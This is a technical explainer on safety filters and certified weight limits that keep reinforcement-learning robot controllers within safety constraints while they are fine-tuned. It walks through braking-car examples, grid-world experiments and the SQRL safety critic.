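# Separate safety filters for reinforcement-learning policies that keep adapting

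## Why fine-tuning can erode a learned constraint, and what a separate safety filter does

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Engineers use this method for robots, drones, and language models. Often the controller must do a job while staying within a limit. For example, a robot arm should close a drawer without tipping the coffee mug in front of it. Training can teach both, but further training on a new job (fine-tuning) can make the controller less reliable at staying within the old limit, even as it gets better at the new job.

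One remedy is a safety filter, a separate component between the controller and the machine that checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces any that would lead to harm. Fine-tuning changes the controller but not the filter. Control engineers also call this approach run time assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a filter lets engineers use new kinds of controller before methods for verifying them catch up, which takes years or decades. But the filter relies on its own assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, which can go out of date.

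### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state from the present state and action. "Markov" means that, given the present state, earlier states and actions don't affect what comes next. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1.

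*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) introduces several robot benchmarks, one of which illustrates these terms. The state is a list of 53 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the goal and a coffee mug. The action is four numbers that set how far the gripper moves in each direction and how much it closes. The reward rises as the arm gets closer to finishing its task, such as closing a drawer. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, which reaches 90 when the mug lies flat on the table. Reward and cost are separate signals, so a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

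A constrained problem asks for the highest return among the policies that keep within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing that limit. The one closest to everyday talk of risk caps the chance of a violation, meaning an entry into a state that the constraint forbids:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\pi}\big(s_t\in S_{\text{unsafe}}\ \text{for some } t\le H\big)\le\delta$$

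Here π is the policy, r the reward, H the episode length, S_unsafe the set of forbidden states and δ the tolerated chance of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

Many algorithms replace the probability of a violation with an expected total cost, because a total has the same mathematical form as the return and is easier to optimise. Suppose one episode in a hundred spends 50 steps in forbidden states. The probability of a violation is 1%, but the expected number of violating steps is 0.5 per episode. The expected count is never smaller than the probability, so the same cap is at least as strict when applied to the count, and sometimes much stricter. The two limits coincide if the episode ends at the first violation, since the count is then either 0 or 1. *Safe Reinforcement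 Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) rewrites the limit on the probability as a limit of δ on cumulative cost.

### How fine-tuning erodes the constraint

A modern policy is a neural network that stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, θ. A common way to teach it a constraint is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference. Coursey and colleagues do this in one of their methods, with a multiplier of 5. After this training, the task and the constraint are not stored in separate groups of weights.

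Suppose someone then fine-tunes the network for a new reward and leaves out the cost. Let J(θ) be the return on the new task and C(θ) the chance of violating the old constraint. Each update adds η∇J to θ, where η is a small step size and the gradient ∇J points in the direction that raises J fastest. This changes C by approximately η times the inner product of ∇J and ∇C. Nothing in the update prevents that product from being positive, and when it is, the update raises the chance of a violation as well as the return.

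Sometimes the reward directly conflicts with the constraint. In another benchmark from Coursey and colleagues, a simulated two-legged runner earns reward for speed, but the constraint caps its speed at about 3.2 m/s. Fine-tuning on reward alone makes the runner exceed the cap.

Fine-tuning can also erode a constraint when the new task doesn't conflict with it but provides no training signal about it. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this effect for skills in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They divided a task's states into those the agent meets early in fine-tuning and those it reaches only later. While the agent practised on the early states, its behaviour in the later ones deteriorated, often badly, because the same weights determined its behaviour in both.

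One of the toy examples from Wołczyk and colleagues has only two weights. An agent walks right from its home to fetch an apple, then left to return. It steps right with probability σ(w·o + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already suit the return trip. With c = 0.1, w = −0.3 and b = −3, values chosen here for illustration, the agent steps left about 95% of the time on both trips, which is correct for the return but wrong for the way out. Training on the way out raises b, and by the time b reaches +3, the agent steps right about 95% of the time on both trips. No update penalised walking home, but b affects both decisions. With a large c, the policy would rely on w instead, so the sign of o would distinguish the two trips and the agent would forget little. Experiments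 by Wołczyk and colleagues confirmed that small values of c lead to forgetting and large ones protect against it.

The same arithmetic describes a constraint if "stay behind the line" replaces "walk home". This is an inference, since these experiments concerned skills, but Coursey and colleagues saw something similar with the mug. When the arm's task changed from closing a faucet to pushing a button, the mug costs of a standard constrained algorithm jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed and the algorithm still received the cost signal. They attribute the jump partly to the changed dynamics and partly to the changed reward, but the experiment does not separate the two.

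*RL's Razor* (2025) compared fine-tuning methods on language models and simulated robots, and found that the loss of earlier abilities tracked the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, which measures how much their probabilities for each choice differ. For the same gain on the new task, reinforcement learning changed the policy less than supervised fine-tuning did and caused less forgetting. One could therefore try to limit the erosion of a learned constraint by penalising changes to the weights that mattered before. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, who measured the loss of safe behaviour in small grid worlds in *SafeAdapt* (2026), argue that such a penalty only encourages the weights to stay close to their old values, so a strong enough reward overrides it.

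### The parts of a safety filter

A separate safety filter keeps the constraint entirely outside θ. The task policy is then the network that earns the reward and that fine-tuning changes. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of most existing designs, describes a monitor, a fallback policy and an intervention rule around the task policy. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division.

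A car driving towards a wall illustrates the parts of a safety filter. The fallback policy is a controller designed only to keep the system safe, and here it brakes as hard as it can, at 5 m/s². The monitor accepts a proposed action only if, after the car has taken it for the next instant, the fallback could still stop the car before the wall. A car at speed v that brakes at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s and 5 m/s². The rule of intervention determines what happens when the monitor rejects an action.

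The monitor has to look ahead because a system can enter a permitted state from which failure is unavoidable. A car doing 10 m/s at 9 m from the wall has hit nothing, yet it can no longer avoid the crash. Hsu and colleagues therefore distinguish the permitted states from the safe set, which contains only those permitted states from which some sequence of available actions avoids failure for ever. A filter holds an estimate of the safe set and keeps the system inside it. Some monitors store the estimate as a function that returns a safety margin for each state, as the braking formula does. Others simulate the fallback afresh at every control cycle and check where it ends up. Others use a safety critic, a function learned from data that estimates the margin or the chance of a later violation. Hsu and colleagues warn that a filter that uses a neural network for this has no guarantee by default,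 however well it works in practice.

Filters commonly intervene in one of two ways. A switching filter hands control to the fallback whenever the proposed action fails the check. A correcting filter substitutes the passing action closest to the proposed one, which is called action projection when the filter finds it by optimisation. Suppose the car is 11.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the filter checks every tenth of a second, and the task policy proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s². A tenth of a second later the car would be doing 10.3 m/s with 10.49 m left, and it would need 10.61 m to stop, so the action fails. A switching filter brakes at 5 m/s². A correcting filter lets the car accelerate at about 2.4 m/s², the most that still leaves room to stop.

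Switching is simple, and it interferes as rarely as possible if the monitor has the largest possible safe set. But when a task policy keeps pressing against the edge of that set, control flips back and forth between the two policies and the machine jerks, as Wang and colleagues note. Correction gives smoother motion but requires solving a small optimisation problem in every cycle. The condition in that problem is often a control barrier function, a function of the state whose value may fall only slowly near the edge of the safe set. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) still classes both rules as binary, with projection making the same all-or-nothing choice implicitly.

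Under either rule, the guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the fallback can keep the car safe from its current state. The filter allows an action only if the fallback could still keep the car safe afterwards, so at the next step at least one acceptable action exists, the fallback's own, and the same holds at every later step. Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter with this property keeps the system safe under any task policy, provided that the starting state passes the check and the model of the dynamics holds. The fallback may never have to act, but it must remain available. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which extends the framework to AI systems that interact with people, stresses that the theorem holds for any fallback policy as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether that fallback will succeed. A weak fallback can rescue the system from fewer states, which makes the filter more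 restrictive but still safe.

The guarantee covers "every possible task policy", including any produced by fine-tuning. The monitor's formula uses the distance, the speed and the proposed action, but not the task policy's weights. If someone fine-tuned the driver for speed until it lost all caution, it might approach the wall at 20 m/s, and the filter would brake at 40 m instead of 10 m. If braking actually delivers 5 m/s² on that road, no change to the task policy can cause a crash.

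### What "separate" requires

This protection holds only if no gradient from the task reward reaches the filter's parameters and every action the machine executes passes through the filter.

Engineers can easily break the gradient condition by accident. When training on camera images, they may let the task policy and the safety critic share the layers that process the image, to save computation. Reward updates then change the shared layers, so the critic's outputs drift even though its own final layers are unchanged, and fine-tuning can again erode the constraint.

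The other condition fails if the filter runs during training and someone removes it at deployment, or if some commands reach the motors by another route. The task policy then acts without the filter's protection, and it may have lost the constraint it learned. Anisimov and colleagues accept that filters can guarantee safety after unrestricted adaptation, but point out that filters don't show whether the adapted policy is itself safe and may hide its forgetting. A driving policy that has lost all caution still looks safe behind a working filter. One way to look for this loss would be to count interventions, the occasions when the filter changes the task policy's action.

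A separate filter can still pass information to the policy. Hsu and colleagues describe systems that add the filter's safety margin to the task reward, so that the policy learns to avoid triggering interventions. The filter's parameters can also change during fine-tuning. In *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), the safety critic and the fallback keep learning as the robot gathers experience, but they learn from violations and never from the task reward.

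Mestres and colleagues raise a different objection, that putting a filter around an unconstrained policy does not address the original problem of finding the best policy that respects the constraint. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reply by treating the filter as part of the environment, so that every action the task policy takes has a safe effect. They prove that the system never leaves the safe set, whatever sequence of policies the learning algorithm produces, and that a perfect filter does not reduce final performance. Their assumptions include a start inside the safe set, dynamics that do not change over time, and a filter that is perfect and stays the same.

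### When the filter becomes wrong

Those assumptions fail when it rains. On the wet road the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², so it needs 20 m to stop from 10 m/s. A filter built for 5 m/s² still waits until the car is 10 m from the wall before braking fully. After one second of braking, the car is moving at 7.5 m/s with 1.25 m to go. The monitor's formula now gives a stopping distance of 5.6 m, so the monitor detects the danger, but the brakes are already fully on and the filter has no better action available. The car hits the wall at about 7 m/s (the square root of 10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10). The task policy did not cause the filter's error, but a cautious policy that braked early on its own might have stopped the car in time, while one that had learned to leave the braking to the filter would not have.

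With better brakes that slow it at 10 m/s², the car needs only 5 m to stop, but the same filter still intervenes at 10 m and so forbids some safe driving. This error hurts nobody, but it is harder to notice than one that causes a crash, because a needless intervention looks just like a useful one. A filter is stale when its decisions no longer match the system, whether it allows unsafe actions or forbids safe ones.

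Engineers can build some tolerance into a filter. In Hsu and colleagues' framework, the model of the dynamics includes a disturbance representing wind, motor wear and modelling error, and a robust filter protects against every disturbance within a chosen range. A filter designed for any braking rate from 2.5 m/s² upwards would have saved the car in the rain, but it would also brake at 20 m on every dry day, twice as early as the original brakes require. The wider the range, the more the filter restricts the machine, and the guarantee still doesn't hold outside that range. Hsu and colleagues compare the chosen range to a self-driving car's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the car has to work safely.

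Three kinds of change can make a filter unreliable. First, the dynamics can change because of rain, new brakes or a worn motor, so that the same action no longer has the same effect. Second, the task policy can change. This doesn't affect the braking formula, but it does affect a safety critic like that of Thananjeyan and colleagues, which estimates the chance of a violation if the current policy continues, so its estimate is wrong for a policy that behaves differently. Third, the filter's inputs can change, often just because of the weather, which *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) names as a cause of subtle perception failures. If fog makes a sensor report 20 m to the wall when 10 m remain, the filter applies a correct formula to the wrong distance.

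## Grid-world agents that forget a constraint, and a limit on weight updates as the alternative

An alternative to a separate filter is to leave the constraint in the task policy and limit how far fine-tuning can move the weights. Anisimov and colleagues tried this in two grid worlds small enough to check the policy's choice in every state. This also let them measure exactly how much of a learned constraint ordinary fine-tuning removes.

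### Two grid worlds with known hazards

In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a square grid of ice by stepping up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward. The source task and the new task have holes in different places, and one of the network's inputs indicates which task the agent faces. In Poisoned Apple, the agent walks around a 5×5 grid, gaining 1 for each safe apple and losing 1 for each poisoned one, and the episode continues after a mistake. The apples are in different places in the new task. The network receives no task label, but its input includes the position of every apple.

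Anisimov and colleagues call an action unsafe in a given state if it could put the agent in a hole or on a poisoned apple at the next step. They call a state safety-critical if it has at least one unsafe action. They began each experiment with a policy that had been trained on the source task and then trained further until its preferred action was safe in every safety-critical state.

They then fine-tuned this policy on the new task in three ways. The baseline was plain PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A second version added elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered on the source task:

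$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{source}}\big)^2$$

L_new is the loss on the new task. F_i estimates how important weight i is from how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in it, and λ, here 5,000, sets the strength of the penalty. The third version, SafeAdapt, confines the weights to a region in which every policy is safe on the source task.

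| Environment | Fine-tuning method | Source task: critical states still safe | Source task: episodes without a violation | Source-task reward | New-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | Plain PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | Plain PPO | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
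| | EWC | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5 | Plain PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On the standard lake, plain fine-tuning kept the policy safe in 88% of critical states, yet only 10% of episodes avoided the holes. An agent that always takes its preferred action repeats the same path, so one bad choice on that path makes it fall into a hole in every episode. The results fit this explanation, since only one of the ten training runs stayed safe.

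In Poisoned Apple, the policies trained with plain fine-tuning and EWC both chose badly in 7% of critical states, but the agent's usual path avoided those states, so it took no poisoned apples in any episode. A test that only ran episodes would have missed these bad choices, which could still cause a violation if the agent started somewhere else.

EWC helped on the lakes but did not prevent the loss. One reason may be that F_i comes from states in the source training, so it can be too low for weights that matter only near hazards the trained agent rarely approaches. Anisimov and colleagues report only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more. But *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) tested six strengths on a simulated runner and found that a stronger penalty did not reliably improve retention of the earlier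 task.

### A region of weights in which every policy is safe

Many settings of a network's weights produce a safe policy. Anisimov and colleagues call a region containing only such settings a Rashomon set. The largest such region is too hard to compute, so they look for a box inside it, with an interval around each weight of the source policy. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) developed this method for classifiers.

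In reinforcement learning, a policy influences which states it visits, so a check on the states that the source policy visits could miss those that a later policy reaches. Anisimov and colleagues avoid this problem by listing every safety-critical state of the source task together with its safe actions. The policy must then prefer a safe action in every listed state, even if it never visits that state.

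"The preferred action is safe" is a yes-or-no condition, which gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. They replace it with the total probability that the policy assigns to safe actions. Suppose three of the four moves from a square are safe. If those three together have more than 3/4 of the probability, the likeliest of them has more than 1/4 and the unsafe move has less than 1/4, so the preferred move must be safe. With M safe actions, the same argument gives the condition

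$$\sum_{a\ \text{safe}}\pi(a\mid s)>\frac{M}{1+M}$$

Below this threshold, the total probability of the safe actions does not determine whether the most likely action is safe. Suppose there are two safe actions and one unsafe action. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the most likely action is safe. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises to 0.61, but the most likely action is now unsafe. The optimiser therefore has to keep the total above the threshold, not just increase it.

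The condition must hold for each of the infinitely many weight settings in the box. Interval bound propagation checks them all at once by computing lower and upper limits layer by layer, ending with limits on each action's score. These limits are always valid, so the method never accepts an unsafe box, but they are often too wide, so it can reject a safe one. Suppose a network computes a hidden value h, then scores a safe move 2h and an unsafe move h. If h can lie anywhere between 0.8 and 2, the safe score lies between 1.6 and 4 and the unsafe score between 0.8 and 2. The safe move always scores higher, since 2h exceeds h, but the two ranges overlap, so the method cannot certify the box. It has to shrink the box until, say, h stays between 0.8 and 1.5, when the lowest safe score (1.6) is above the highest unsafe one (1.5).

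The search looks for the largest-volume box that still passes. It alternates between widening the intervals and adjusting a penalty, which grows while the worst case in the box falls short of the threshold. Because the search can overshoot, Anisimov and colleagues save boxes along the way and keep the last one that passes an exact check.

Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual, except that every update ends by clipping each weight to its interval. If a weight started at 0.50 and may range from 0.47 to 0.53, an update that would move it to 0.56 sets it to 0.53 instead. Every point in the box has passed the check, and clipping returns the weights to the box, so every policy that fine-tuning produces is safe on the source task. This holds for PPO and any other learning algorithm, even if someone chose the training data to do damage.

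### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is deterministic, so after any number of updates, the policy never ranks an unsafe action highest in any state of the source task. It requires finitely many states and actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, and an agent that always takes its highest-ranked action. PPO samples actions at random during training to explore, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that is still learning.

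Labels based only on the next step are enough in the grid worlds because each safe step leads to a square with another safe step available. They would not protect the braking car described earlier, which needs several metres of warning. For constraints that require looking further ahead, Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, a type of safety filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment.

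The guarantee does not cover the new task. There, SafeAdapt's policies learned to avoid the new holes because falling in earned nothing, as the plain PPO policies did. The guarantee also holds only under the source task's dynamics. If the ice became slippery, a previously safe step past a hole might end in the hole, and the certificate would be out of date, like a stale filter.

An agent can also stay safe on the source task while losing skill at it. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the source task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain fine-tuning. The agent still avoided every poisoned apple but had forgotten how to collect some of the good ones.

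### The cost in adaptability

The theorem does not guarantee that the box contains a policy that does well on the new task. In the smaller grids, SafeAdapt matched plain fine-tuning on the new task. On the 8×8 lake, it succeeded 88% of the time, against 100% for the other methods. Anisimov and colleagues report ten runs, but this average and its spread fit seven successes in eight, so the drop may be due to a single failed run.

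These experiments may also understate how much the limit on weight updates hinders learning new tasks. In both environments the network's input identifies the task, so the policy can act differently on each task. Without that information, a new task that required stepping where the old one had a hole would directly conflict with the certificate.

The box shrinks as networks get larger. The policies here had hidden layers of 64 or 256 units. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explain that the limits from interval propagation widen with depth, and that variation in the early layers contributes most to the excess width. In a deep network, the method may therefore leave the early layers almost no room to change. In their experiments with larger models, they certified and updated only a final layer on top of frozen ones.

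Volume is also an imperfect measure of freedom, because a box can be very wide in directions that don't help with the next task. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the second task's data to decide which weights to leave free. This approach requires knowing something about the next task before fixing the limits. A sequence of tasks restricts the policy further, because the weights must stay within the overlap of all the earlier boxes.

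### Evidence from larger controllers

Researchers measure the erosion of a constraint by counting violations when a robot has continuous joint angles, because they can't list all its states. Coursey and colleagues did this with a simulated runner that repeatedly lost and regained a leg while its speed limit stayed the same. Plain PPO accumulated an average violation cost of 7,368 per task. Adding EWC reduced this only to 6,423, a difference well within the variation between runs. Neither policy had learned the limit, and EWC can only preserve what earlier training put into the weights. When they kept EWC and also subtracted the cost from the reward, the average cost fell to 393.

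The same combination did much worse on the robot arm with the coffee mug. It kept the mug costs low through the changes of task but completed only 14% of its tasks. CPO (constrained policy optimisation), whose mug costs jumped when the task changed, completed 85%. CPO's costs jumped again when the arm returned to the button task, even though that task had come up before.

Another option is rehearsal, which means continuing to train on stored experience. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned several parking manoeuvres in sequence. PPO forgot the earlier ones, while SAC (soft actor-critic), which does this, retained them as long as its memory held enough old samples. The experiment measured successful parking rather than safety. Stored examples of violations might preserve a constraint in the same way, but would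 not guarantee that the agent obeys it.

A policy can violate a constraint more often after fine-tuning without having forgotten it. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested models that control robot arms before and after fine-tuning on data with safety annotations. The share of trials with a violation rose from 16.7% to 23.8% for the model π0 and from 16.8% to 37.3% for SmolVLA. But among trials in which the robot engaged with the task at all, violations became less common for both models. Before fine-tuning, many trials had been safe only because the robot did nothing relevant to the task.

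### Keeping the constraint in the weights or in a filter

In the grid worlds, the list of unsafe actions that Anisimov and colleagues use to compute the box could also serve as a filter. A program could check each proposed step against the list and replace any that is unsafe. This would keep even the plain PPO policy out of the source task's holes without limiting its weights, and it would cover randomly sampled actions. If the holes moved, an engineer could replace the list without retraining anything. Anisimov and colleagues did not test such a filter, so their experiments do not directly compare the two approaches.

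SafeAdapt keeps the policy's own choices safe, so the finished policy needs no extra component. This avoids extra computation at run time and the risk that someone deploys the policy without its filter. However, the weights must satisfy the constraint in every critical state at once, while a filter only has to check the current action. Filters are therefore easier to apply to large policies, provided that someone can build a correct one.

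Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, tested a filter on a policy far too large for a useful box around all its weights. They fine-tuned Octo, a general-purpose robot model, to play air hockey by imitating an expert. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) reports that the training used 50,000 updates on 500 recorded trajectories. Octo's violations of limits such as staying on the table surface grew worse during training. When a fixed layer corrected each command using the arm's equations of motion, the same model stayed within the limits at every checkpoint and scored more goals. Octo had never specifically learned these limits, so its growing violations are not clear evidence of forgetting, but the layer worked whatever their cause.

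Engineers can also combine a filter with a limit on weight updates. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a deliberately fragile controller for a four-legged robot. Adding a filter with a recovery policy reduced the average number of falls and other failures during training from 14.25 to 7.5 for trotting and from 69 to 17.5 for jumping. They then froze the original weights and trained only a low-rank correction, in which each layer's change is the product of two thin matrices. With the filter still in place, failures dropped to 0 for trotting and 2 for jumping. A low-rank correction restricts the form of the change but not its size, so it provides no certificate like SafeAdapt's. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test the correction without the filter, so we don't know how much it would protect the robot on its own.

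## SQRL: fine-tuning a policy against a fixed safety critic

For many robots, nobody can write a rule like the braking formula or list the unsafe actions in every state, but it is easy to tell when the robot has fallen over. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) builds a filter from that information alone. Its method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains a safety critic where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, then fine-tunes the policy on a new task while the critic screens every action. This was an early and direct test of whether a constraint stored in a separate network still holds as the policy is fine-tuned.

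### What the critic estimates

The only safety information in the training data is a label I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The label gives no warning, since it changes only once the robot is on the floor. The critic turns it into a forecast through a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk of an action now in terms of the risk one step later:

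$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,g\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{pre}}(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big]$$

P_pre is the dynamics during pre-training, π is the policy that chooses the later actions, and g is the risk discount, between 0 and 1. A failed state has risk 1. In any other state, the risk of an action is g times the average risk at the next step. The critic is a neural network trained to move its output for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation.

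The discount makes distant failures count for less, so a fall that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of g^k. By default, Srinivasan and colleagues set g to 0.7 and reject actions with a risk above 0.1. The filter therefore rejects an action that leads to a certain fall in six steps, which has a risk of 0.12, but allows one that leads to a certain fall in seven, which has a risk of 0.08. Six steps is a short warning in a 500-step episode, and it is enough only if the robot can still avoid falling by then.

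Because of the discount, an action can also pass the threshold when its chance of causing a fall is higher than the threshold. Suppose an action leaves the robot stable 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time tips it so far that it falls one step later. Its discounted risk is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.098, so it passes a threshold of 0.1.

The estimate also depends on π. Early in training the policy often acts unsafely, and a cautious action looks dangerous if the robot does something unsafe right after it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore define the critic's risk for a policy that the critic already constrains, and train it on a small store of recent episodes. Their appendix describes an exception that makes the trained critic slightly different from the one in their proof. When they compute the right-hand side of the equation, they sample a' from the unconstrained policy, because a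 new critic overestimates risk so much that it rejects most safe actions.

### Masking risky actions

The filter works by action masking, which removes the risky actions from the policy's choices and rescales the probabilities of the rest. With a threshold τ, the masked policy is

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

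Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the critic estimates their risks at 0.15, 0.04 and 0.08. A threshold of 0.1 removes the first action, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

A robot with continuous joint commands has too many actions to list, so SQRL samples a batch from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and draws one of the rest, favouring those more likely under the policy. If none passes, the robot takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but led to little further reward in that episode.

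Unlike Recovery RL, SQRL does not train a second policy to fall back on. Every candidate action comes from the task policy. If fine-tuning has made that policy consistently unsafe, all the candidates may be dangerous, and the filter can only choose the least dangerous one.

### Which parts change during fine-tuning

In pre-training, the policy and the critic learn together on an easier task. The policy learns by SAC, which rewards randomness, so the robot visits a wide range of states, including failures. The program also favors actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, where the critic's accuracy matters most. Engineers also have to choose g and τ at this stage, because testing values on the real task would cause failures.

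Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained policy and takes the finished critic as an input. At each step, the algorithm executes a masked action, records the result, and updates the policy's weights and two multipliers in its objective. It never updates the critic.

Other parts of the paper are less clear about whether the critic stays fixed during fine-tuning. The related-work section describes a safety layer that "can adapt in parallel with a fine-tuned policy". The appendix compares critics with and without online training. The caption places that comparison in pre-training, but the text beside it also mentions fine-tuning. The printed algorithm is the most explicit account, and it uses the critic as a frozen filter.

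The separation is only partial, however, because the critic also shapes the policy's training. Apart from a term that rewards randomness, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{\text{target}}(s,a)+\nu\,\big(\tau-Q(s,a')\big)\big]$$

Here a is the action the robot executed, and a' is an action the policy proposes before masking. The multiplier ν grows while the average risk of the proposals is above τ and shrinks when it is below, so the policy learns to propose actions that the mask will allow.

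The task reward never reaches the critic's weights, so SQRL meets the gradient condition for a separate filter. But the constraint also influences the policy's weights. The experiments compare a system that has both the mask and the penalty with one that has neither, so they can't show how much of the safety came from the mask alone. The penalty also depends on the critic's estimate of risk, so the policy can lower it by moving towards dangerous actions that the critic wrongly scores as safe.

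### Results in three simulated tasks

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal while random noise disturbed its moves. The short route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and a longer route went around them. Every method eventually learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with the agent falling into the lava about 1% of the time. The threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. At 0.05 the agent took the longer route, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

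The quadruped, a simulated Minitaur robot, learned to run at 0.3 m/s in pre-training and at 0.4 m/s in fine-tuning. It fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning, and roughly three times as often when trained with the same SAC algorithm but no safety critic. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily here, since each fall ends an episode early and reduces the policy's reward.

In the last task, a policy controlling a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom learned to rotate a cube by a quarter turn and was then fine-tuned to rotate it one and a half times as far. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method but earned less reward than SAC without the critic. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the lower reward to an overly cautious critic. The larger rotation probably takes the cube through positions that were rare in pre-training, so the critic had little evidence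 that they were safe.

These rates come from 2020 simulations using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so they are a poor guide to what a present-day system would achieve. The comparison between the algorithm with and without the critic is still informative, and the version with the critic was safer in all three tasks.

These tasks changed the goal but not the dynamics. Srinivasan and colleagues tested a change in dynamics separately by raising the quadruped's foot friction by 25% while keeping its target speed at 0.3 m/s. They report that the method works there but give no failure rate in the text. They also randomised the friction and the masses of the body and legs, and again report safe learning without giving a number. Raising friction may not be a demanding test of a critic trained before the change, since a robot is more likely to slip when friction falls.

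### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted risk of every policy produced during fine-tuning stays within the threshold. The proof relies on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis but not for the experiments.

| Assumption | What it requires | After a dynamics shift |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The critic gives the true risk of every state and action that the agent experiences | Fails, because the critic learned the risk under the old dynamics |
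| No small risks | If an action can cause a failure at the next step, it does so with a probability above τ | May fail, for example if a damp floor adds a 2% chance of slipping |
| Coverage | The pre-training data include the states and actions met in fine-tuning | Often fails, because new dynamics lead to new states |
| A way out | Every state short of failure has an action that can lead to another such state | May fail, for example if weaker brakes make some crashes unavoidable |

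Accuracy fails because the Bellman equation averages over P_pre, so more pre-training under the old dynamics would not help.

The critic's training data may not cover what the policy does, even when the dynamics stay the same. A quadruped running at 0.4 m/s reaches combinations of speed and posture that were rare at 0.3 m/s. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that data from a cautious safety policy also contains few of the actions that a task policy will propose, such as dragging a bag along a table. SQRL reduces this problem by favouring borderline actions in pre-training, but only for the pre-training task. Srinivasan and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as a subject for future work.

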